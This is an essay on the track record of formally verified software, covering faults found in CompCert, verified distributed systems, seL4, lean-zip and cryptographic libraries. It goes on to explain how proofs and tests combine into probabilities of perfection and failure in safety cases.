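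A proof can depend on an ordinary assumption that turns out to be false. The compiler researcher John Regehr gives the example of binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding half. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* proves an outline of the method correct and then turns it into C. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. This always works for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit integer in C goes no higher than 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum does not fit and the program may look in a nonsensical place. Joshua Bloch pointed this out in 2006. The proof's reasoning was correct, but its model of integers did not match C's.

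### A verified compiler among ten others

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of the translation preserves the meaning of the program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a tool called Csmith.

Csmith writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. Writing such programs is difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that make a program meaningless and 52 that leave the compiler a choice. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran every compiled version and compared a number summarising its final state. If one compiler disagreed with the rest, it was probably wrong. In three years, they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

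They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. That includes CompCert, which mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, as it would if the comparison treated −1 as a large positive number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C program and was unverified at the time. In response, the main developer extended the proof to cover part of the front end.

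Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The model did not include this limit because the developers expected the next tool, the assembler, to reject such instructions. The assembler did reject them, so the mistake did not go unnoticed.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the *middle end*, which rewrites programs to make them faster, of every other compiler they tested. They found none in CompCert's middle end, which was verified. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

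This is some of the best evidence that proof reduces faults, because Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to test middle ends. But its programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so it could not find faults in how a compiler handles those. Testing had also improved the unverified compilers. As LLVM's developers fixed the bugs that Csmith found, the share of Csmith's programs that LLVM mistranslated fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. A compiler can therefore have a low error rate on Csmith's programs without a proof, though nobody could be sure that the rate would stay low on other kinds of programs.

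Later researchers found faults even in verified parts of CompCert. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, cites two. One was in an analysis of the values that variables can take, and the proof missed it because the specification was too weak to rule it out. The other was in a helper function whose proof relied on a false axiom.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which must agree even when some crash or messages go missing. The rules for reaching agreement, called *protocols*, are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and used tools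 that disrupted the network and the disk.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Verdi, one of the three systems, deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. A client could also insert a second command into the text of the first, because the code that packed the message did not mark where the text ended.

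One of these eleven bugs is harder to classify. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, another server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function responsible came from verified code. It computed the right answer in the proof assistant's logic, where memory is unlimited, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use on a real machine.

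Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers discard duplicate requests so that, for example, a repeated request to add 1 to a counter doesn't add 2. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised, but someone who relied on the word "verified" could easily have expected it. The second bug was in a test program for Chapar that was meant to check that a photo had arrived but instead rechecked a condition already known to hold.

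The remaining three bugs were in the tools, though not in the parts that reason about proofs. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's output only as far as the first message. If the underlying prover crashed, the crash report came after that message, so the build program reported success, even for a program that asserted a contradiction. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash immediately, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

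For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the numbers directly, since the unverified systems were larger, did far more and had many users to report problems, while the verified ones were research prototypes. Still, it is impressive that a deliberate search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems when mature systems continue to have them.

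On its own, a proof of the protocol, the famously difficult part of such a system, would have addressed few of the problems in the same sample. Only 12 of the 555 reports, about 2%, were protocol bugs. The code that stores data on each machine accounted for 230 reports and the management tools for 160.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the absence of protocol bugs by redundancy. A single programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but in verified code it must coincide with a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it. The shim layer had no such protection. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no shim bugs. The researchers also wrote tests for the assumptions rather than the verified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This supports Paulson's reply to Fetzer, because people can check many of a proof's assumptions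 without proving them.

### seL4 and the processor beneath it

seL4 is an operating-system *kernel* (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), the core that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers published a list of what their 2009 proof assumed to be correct, which included the C compiler, the assembly code, the startup code, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. Later work connected the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct on those processors. In 2013 Toby Murray and others proved that seL4 lets information pass between programs only as its security policy allows.

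In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploit how fast processors work. A processor often guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can detect the traces by measuring how long later memory accesses take. Meltdown used this to read memory that belongs to the operating system. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate Spectre with a fragment like this one:

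```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
  r = a[i];
}
```

The first line ensures that the program reads only entries that exist. In a simple model of the processor, someone could prove that the fragment affects only the parts of the cache that correspond to `i`, `r` and the array `a`. This is false on many real processors. If `i` is too large but the processor predicts that it is small enough, the processor fetches whatever lies beyond the array, which leaves a trace in the cache.

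The theorem that Murray and his co-authors proved covered only *storage channels*, in which one program changes data that another can read. Spectre works through timing, which their model left out, so *SoK* goes too far in describing it as violating the property they verified. The theorem was still true after Spectre was disclosed in January 2018, but a user who had taken it to mean that secrets could not leak was wrong.

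The published list of assumptions included that "the hardware behaves as modelled", so a careful reader had years of warning that the hardware might be a problem. But the assumption was too general for anyone to learn from it that processors leaked secrets when they guessed which instructions to run next. Murray and van Oorschot add that there is no guarantee the models won't need to include some other exotic feature next year.

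Whether a model is accurate enough also depends on what it is used to prove. Murray and van Oorschot examined a description of ARM processors about 7,000 lines long. ARM's manual leaves some results unspecified, so they may differ from one moment to the next, but the description represents each by the same fixed value. This probably doesn't harm a proof that one program cannot read another's memory, but it would also let someone prove that an instruction always returns the same unspecified result, which is false of real chips.

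In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala (2018) proposes verifying the software and the processor together, with time included in the model. The description of the processor's instructions would then be an internal step in the proof, and any serious mistake in it would show up when the two halves of the proof failed to fit together. People would still have to trust the description of the circuits. Meltdown and Spectre are a good argument for this approach because they arise from an interaction between software and hardware that can each look secure in isolation.

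### A compression program proved correct in Lean

Chlipala also argues that a modest theorem can bring large security benefits. In a *buffer overflow*, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker take control. A program with this fault could do almost anything, so it would fail nearly any specification. Even a proof that a route-finding program returns only places on the map would rule out buffer overflows.

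A 2026 test of lean-zip gave some idea of how this works in practice. Ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a standard compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. Their main theorem was that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. According to slides from Lean, the program also passed zlib's tests, and by June the caller could choose the theorem's size limit.

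In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes setting Claude to attack lean-zip in April. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs, ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in its own code, but Claude reported two other bugs.

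The serious one was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It holds the sum in 64 bits, which roll over like the digits of a car's odometer:

```
n      = 2^64 − 1
n + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23
```

One bug was in the Lean 4 runtime and affected every version that existed at the time. When a damaged 156-byte ZIP file claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read far more into them. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code used the file's stated size without checking it and tried to reserve more memory than the machine had, so the program crashed.

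kirancodes credits verification with a remarkably robust program, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. The unverified archive reader had no memory faults of its own either, which suggests that much of the credit belongs to the Lean language, whose ordinary code cannot write outside its arrays. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed. An attacker would send a file made in some other way, and the theorem does not determine what happens then. As with the sorting function that returned nothing, the theorem leaves out something users want, since a "compressor" that never made anything smaller could satisfy it.

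### Cryptographic libraries

Engineers often verify cryptographic code because it is short and mathematical, and because mistakes in it can do serious harm. For example, the Debian project's faulty change to OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, left people with keys that others could guess (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, 2026).

HACL\*, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux, has the longest record. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), one of its creators sums up nine years of use. The project generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. Twice, the team found mistakes in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. These bugs were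 typically in code for unusual machines. Bhargavan gives no exact count.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also makes libcrux, a newer library that is only partly verified. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Nadim Kobeissi replied within hours. His company, Symbolic Software, is in open dispute with Cryspen, so his tone deserves some caution, but he published the lines of code in question for readers to check.

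One example in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Part of the method expands a small number y of d bits by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping any fraction:

```
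correct:        (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d      y = 0, d = 1 gives 0
specification:  (3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d         y = 0, d = 1 gives 832
```

The number 1664 is right for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329, and someone had used it in both places. The program that users run had the correct formula. The error was only in the specification, where it had been for 18 months.

A serious attempt to prove that the program matches its specification would have exposed the mistake, because the two give different answers and no sound verifier would accept a proof that they agree. Symbolic Software therefore cannot be right that even complete proofs would only have shown this program correct against the wrong definition. The mistake survived because nobody had checked that step. The build system was set to accept the relevant module without proof, although Cryspen's documentation listed the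 module as verified.

A third example from Kobeissi had the same cause. A module contained a lemma that certain numbers between 0 and 4095 were always 0 or 1. By default, the build system skipped modules that took a long time to verify, including this one, and Kobeissi found no automatic test that turned the checking on. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting any change. That was wrong for this module, because the verifier had never examined the proof.

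Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists 13 faults in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal, and a counter that could return to zero and reuse a value meant to be used once. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Cryspen has confirmed part of the list. Its security advisory (GCVE, *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*) credits Kobeissi for two of the faults it fixed, and Symbolic Software (2026) records that Cryspen fixed two more in March.

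Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same kinds of failure, though they were better managed, with clearer documentation and proofs that really ran. Both libraries in this comparison were verified, so learning how many faults verification prevented would require an equally thorough search of an unverified library.

The translation between a program and its model can also go wrong. The proofs for libcrux apply to a translation of its Rust code into the verifier's language, made by a tool called hax. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, wrote five insecure programs that pass their tests and go through hax without a warning, but whose security flaws do not appear in the translation. He planted these flaws deliberately, so they show what a dishonest or unlucky programmer could get past the tool, but not how often this happens.

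Verification sometimes finds bugs before a proof is finished. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verifiers working on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, found that some bytes could be wrong when a program asked for a hash function's output in several pieces. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a new standard for digital signatures, both use the function this way. But SymCrypt's own team had found the bug independently by comparing the library's output with that of other implementations.

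Verifying well-tested code may turn up very little. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports a large effort that found no new memory-safety holes, though it did find missing safety labels, misleading comments and some wrong results from operations that shift several numbers at once. The paper attributes the lack of new holes to Rust's existing tests. For the properties they cover, the proofs gave assurance about every input, including those no test had tried. But they can hardly have reduced the number of memory faults much if there were none left to find.

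### "Provable security" and Rabin's scheme

Cryptographers use "proof" in another sense, and the record of those proofs should be judged separately from that of verified software. They call a scheme *provably secure* if someone has shown that breaking it would require solving a problem that everyone believes to be hard. These proofs are about the scheme's design rather than a program, and people have usually written them by hand.

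MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* gives the example of Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme. The user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. Anyone can send the user a message m by squaring it and transmitting the remainder after dividing by n. The user reads the message by finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes.

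Rabin proved that anybody else who could find such roots could also factor n. Suppose someone has a method for finding them. They choose a number x, square it and give the method the remainder. It returns some y whose square has the same remainder, so n divides (x − y)(x + y). Most remainders have four roots, and the method cannot know which one the person started from. Half the time y is neither x nor n − x, and then x − y shares exactly one prime with n. With tiny numbers:

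```
n = 7 × 11 = 77
choose x = 10:   10² = 100, remainder 23
roots of 23:     10, 32, 45, 67
if y = 32:       32 − 10 = 22, and 22 and 77 share the factor 11
```

So if factoring is hard, reading the messages is hard too. The argument is correct, but an attacker can use the same reasoning, because the user's decryption is a method for finding roots. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the scheme becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a chosen number and revealing the answer. For example, the attacker squares 10, sends 23, receives 32 and calculates the secret primes. If the answer is 10 or 67, the attacker tries again with another number.

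Rabin's theorem covered attackers who only intercept messages, but real attackers can do more. In 1998, for example, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages that followed his failed attempts. A program proved to implement Rabin's scheme correctly would still have the scheme's weakness.

MIRI describes two other ways in which provable security can fail. The conclusion can depend on an unproved assumption, as it does here, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The argument can also contain a mistake. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later others easily broke the scheme because the proof had an error that nobody had noticed. A proof assistant could have caught that error, but it would have accepted Rabin's argument, which contains no mistake.

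### Where the remaining faults gathered

The table sorts the faults from the four investigations that classified them. It leaves out CompCert's crashes, which Yang and colleagues did not classify, and counts Verdi's memory failure with the unverified surroundings, as Fonseca and colleagues did.

| Software | Verified code | Specification, model or proof | Unverified surroundings | Tools and runtime |
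|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of these 39 faults, 27 were in the unverified surroundings. The column of zeros makes the record look slightly better than it is, given Verdi's memory failure and the two later faults in CompCert. Those three exceptions came from a specification that was too weak, a false axiom and a model without memory limits. None depended on the proof checker accepting an invalid step. The table contains no soundness bugs, the kind of fault that so alarmed Lean users in 2026.

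For the properties that people proved, verification seems to have removed nearly all the faults that a determined search could find. The best evidence is the comparison with other compilers, in which the same tests found faults in every unverified middle end. The benefit for whole products is smaller and much less certain, because users also depend on the parts nobody verified.

The way people choose what to verify makes it hard to be more exact. Until recently a proof took experts years, so they picked small programs with clear purposes and wrote them with the proof in mind. Murray and van Oorschot observe that people who verify software often change a program or restrict its use to make the proof possible. Simple code written by careful people would have had fewer faults than average even without a proof. Most of these programs also had few users, so any faults were less likely to be found.

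Comparing the verified and unverified parts of the same project avoids some of this difficulty, because the same team wrote both. In CompCert and HACL\* the unverified parts were clearly worse, but they also do a different job. They handle badly formed files, failing disks and the quirks of particular machines, where any programmer makes mistakes. People often leave these parts unverified because they are hard to specify.

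Cheaper proofs may weaken this selection. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes an AI system that added proofs to two libraries already in use without changing the code that runs. The paper reports that a full verification took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in fees. The developers had not simplified these libraries for verification, but in at least one of them the proofs cover the portable version of the code and omit the faster versions for particular processors. A fair test would verify a random half of the modules in a large ordinary program and count the faults that users later found in each half.

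## From a correctness proof to a probability of failure

People who depend on a reactor's shutdown system or an aircraft's flight controls want to know how likely the system is to fail. A correctness proof does not give them that probability, and neither does a count of faults. A fault causes a failure only in particular circumstances, so a program with a single fault might fail every day or never.

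American rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, applies this to 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. If an aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, each kind of failure may happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

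Regulators judged software mainly by how carefully people had built and checked it. The guidelines that Rushby discusses set 57 objectives for software that may fail about once in 100,000 hours, and 66 for software that may fail only once in a billion hours. It was hard to see why nine more objectives should make a program ten thousand times more reliable.

### What testing can support

Engineers can measure a program's failure rate by running it on inputs that occur as often in the test as in real use. But a program that fails once in N *demands* (occasions on which it has to act) still has about a 37% chance of passing N tests in a row. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) report that someone who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure to be 99% sure that the program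 fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the same calculation, a limit of one failure in a billion demands would take about 4.6 billion tests. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, even a billion hours of testing would take 114,000 years.

Running many simulated copies at once shortens the time testing takes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap, fast computers had made much longer tests practical over the previous 20 years. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the *test oracle*, which decides if each result is right, makes mistakes.

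### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, suggested a different way to use the evidence from careful development. He calls a program *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. An assessor can rarely be certain that a program is perfect but can give it a probability. This *probability of perfection* is the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same care.

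On this view, the nine extra objectives do not move a faulty program from one failure rate to a lower one. They make it more likely that the program has no dangerous faults at all, and a formal proof does the same. Rushby connects this with the failure rate:

```
P(fails on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(fails on a demand | imperfect)
```

Perfect programs never fail, so the chance of failure is the chance that the program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect program fails. An assessor who knows nothing about the second factor can set it to 1, and the chance of failure is then at most the chance of imperfection.

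The formula lets engineers replace some testing with proof. In his keynote slides *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, Rushby (2013) gives the example of nuclear protection systems, which engineers test at great expense to show that they fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a proof and other checks supported a 90% probability of perfection, the tests would only have to show that an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

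Perfection requires more than correctness, because a program can meet its specification and still fail. In February 2005 two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the cause. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and whichever one seemed healthier took charge. The one in charge had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both of the others had failed. Rushby uses the case as an example of correct but imperfect software, because the mistake was in the requirements.

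### Combining a proof with tests

A probability of perfection is most useful for systems with long lives. If q is the chance that an imperfect program fails on any one demand, then

```
P(survives n demands) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − q)^n
```

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, or that it has a 90% chance of being perfect.

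Most people would want more than that from an aircraft. If the software has a 10% chance of being imperfect, and imperfect software would fail on one flight in 100, passengers on each of the first flights face a one in 1,000 risk of a failure. Tests can rule out such a high failure rate fairly quickly.

Suppose that an imperfect program fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the program in question has just handled 1,000 demands without a failure. A perfect program was certain to do this, and an imperfect one had a chance of 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. For an assessor who had given perfection a probability of 0.9 because of a proof, the usual Bayesian calculation goes:

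```
perfect, given the tests:    0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368)  ≈ 0.961
survives 1,000 more demands: 0.961 + 0.039 × 0.368      ≈ 0.98
```

An assessor with little evidence beyond the tests might have started at 0.1.

| After 1,000 demands without a failure | Prior of 0.9 | Prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of perfection | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Chance of failing on the next demand | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
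| Chance of surviving the next 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Chance of surviving the next million | 0.96 | 0.23 |

Both assessors saw the same tests, but their forecasts differ because they began with different beliefs about whether the program was perfect. The difference grows as the forecast covers more demands. An imperfect program would almost certainly fail at least once in a million demands, so the chance of no failures is about the same as the chance that the program is perfect.

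The failure rate of one in 1,000 was only a guess, and the program may be perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo show that an assessor can avoid guessing by using the failure rate that gives the worst forecast. A program that fails often would have failed during the tests, and one that hardly ever fails poses little threat. The worst rate lies in between, where a program could easily pass the tests and then fail. For 1,000 past and 1,000 future demands, that rate is close to one in 1,000, so the example was already near the worst case. With the worst rates, the chances of surviving the next 1,000 demands are 0.97 and 0.48.

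A prior that sounds cautious can be much less safe. An assessor might assume that an imperfect program is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1, so it would fail on half of all demands on average. Such a program would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so passing them would raise the probability of perfection from 0.1 to 0.99, instead of to 0.23.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes this reasoning as an explanation of how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, too few to forecast the safety of the hundreds of millions its whole fleet may eventually make. With a prior of 0.9 and worst-case failure rates, 1,000 failure-free flights support a 97% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure, but only a 93% chance for the next 10,000. Regulators need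 enough confidence for the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next few, when the fleet is larger.

A single critical failure ends this process because it reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly perfect system normally take the system out of service and repair it. The repair creates a new program that needs its own assessment.

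### A complex channel and a simple one

Engineers often protect a dangerous plant with two separate systems, or *channels*, either of which can shut it down. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail once in a million demands, but they actually do so once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

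Littlewood met this problem in the early 1990s while helping to assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it perfect. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby show that when the second channel may be perfect, an assessor can multiply after all, provided that one of the two numbers is a probability of imperfection. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B:

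```
P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
             = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. It is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The second line requires A's failure to be independent of B's imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds if both probabilities are known, because perfection concerns every demand B could face, so A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about whether B is perfect. Hard demands don't invalidate the calculation, because the first line already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

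A simple channel is also the easiest to verify, so the result suggests that a proof is worth most there. But an extra channel can cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, and a monitor, working as its designers had specified, treated the correct reading as impossible and triggered a reset.

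### Doubts that both channels share

No assessor knows the two probabilities, and the estimates may rise and fall together. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the designers understood what the plant needs, in which case both risks are negligible. If the designers misunderstood, A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. On average, A's failure rate is one in 1,000 and B's probability of imperfection is 1%, as before. But the chance of both failing is 10% × 1% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the averages gives one in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

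Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting the shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assuming that the whole system fails if any of them is justified:

```
P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a lower probability for causes common to several channels. With the earlier figures for A and B, the total is about one in 50,000. Improving both channels until each probability is one in 10,000 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly more than one in 100,000. A better proof of channel B cannot reduce C if the doubt is about what both channels should do.

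Another method does not assume that the estimates are independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The result is less reassuring than it sounds because it does not limit the failure rate in the other 15% of cases.

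### Doubt about logic and doubt about the world

Engineers organise all this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states claims, presents evidence such as proofs and test results, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, argues that there are only two ways to doubt a safety case. *Logic doubt* is doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. *Epistemic doubt* is doubt that the premises, which rest on what people know about the system and its surroundings, are true and complete.

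Formal verification can remove nearly all doubt about the logic. To show what doubt remains, Rushby mentions a formally correct proof of the existence of God, checked with a proof assistant. It formalises Anselm's eleventh-century ontological argument. The proof will not convert most readers, who will look for the problem in the premises or in what the conclusion means. The record of verified software supports this focus on premises and meaning.

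Rushby would like software to check the reasoning of a whole safety case. Where the case depends on expert judgement, its formal version would include a step amounting to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached. This would show exactly where the case relies on judgement, though it would not make the judgement more reliable. Reviewers could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow.

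Engineers can sometimes exchange one kind of doubt for the other. A system that tolerates only certain kinds of component failure is simple, but engineers have to be right about which kinds will occur. A system that tolerates almost any misbehaviour needs fewer assumptions about the world but a more complicated design, which a proof can help with. Rushby also recommends describing the world with simple limits instead of detailed simulations. Judging whether a car always stops within a certain distance is easier than judging every equation in a model of its brakes.

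The hardest epistemic doubt is whether anyone has overlooked a hazard. Engineers can search systematically for hazards, but Rushby sees no way to prove that they have found them all.

### Where the prior comes from

All these calculations need a probability of perfection assigned before testing, and the published figures are mostly judgements. For a small, simple program that people have verified very carefully, Rushby (2009) suggests allowing a chance of about one in 10,000 that the formal statements are wrong, another one in 10,000 for gaps in what the proof covers, and one in 100,000 for a fault in the verification tools.

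Rushby ranks wrong statements as the greatest danger, but gaps caused the most trouble in the record of verified software. Every project in that record had at least one fault, so figures like these don't fit whole products. Rushby was considering only critical failures in much simpler programs. Even for those, a track record could support a figure of one in 10,000 only if it covered many thousands of similar programs. Testers face the same difficulty with very low failure rates. Claims of 90% or 99% need far less evidence, and they were already useful in the examples above.

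Expert opinion is a weak substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. A software assessor sees few systems and may never find out which were perfect. The record of past products is also limited evidence, because years without a failure do not prove that a program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that such a program is perfect or very nearly so, and include the small remaining failure rate in the calculation. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, also look for cautious ways to use experience with earlier, similar systems.

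A very good safety record can have more than one explanation. In 2013 Rushby could say that no airliner had crashed because of its software. (Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have crashed since then, after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.) Rushby did not know which of two explanations accounted for that record. Careful development might have left less than one chance in ten million of a dangerous fault. Or it might have left a chance of one in 10,000, while extensive testing kept the failure rate of any imperfect software below one in 1,000.

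Better data would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini later proposed asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a given objective would ever fail because of the kind of mistake that objective was meant to prevent.

### When more good news lowers confidence

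A *multi-legged* safety case has two separate lines of argument for the same claim. One leg might be a proof and the other a set of tests, so if one is unsound the other may still hold. Littlewood and Wright built a mathematical model of such a case. The proof depends on a specification and the tests on an oracle, either of which might be wrong.

The second leg often reduces doubt. In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and the two together leave 4.5%. If the legs were independent, the combined doubt would be the product of the two, about 1.4%. They are not independent because people who misunderstand what a program should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle.

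In another example, adding a successful proof to successful tests makes the assessor less confident:

| Evidence | Confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 successful tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This assessor is almost certain that the specification is right but thinks that only about 1% of programs would be perfect, so with a correct specification the proof should nearly always fail. The model also assumes that the proof would succeed for any program if the specification were wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, in which case passing 10,006 tests is no evidence that the program is correct.

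Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold exactly these beliefs, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. Two unrealistic assumptions make the effect unusually strong in their example. The first is that a wrong specification would accept every program. The second is that a successful proof is very surprising, when it is much less so because engineers normally revise a program until the proof succeeds. The effect is not limited to software. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that more varied evidence does not always give a scientific hypothesis stronger support.

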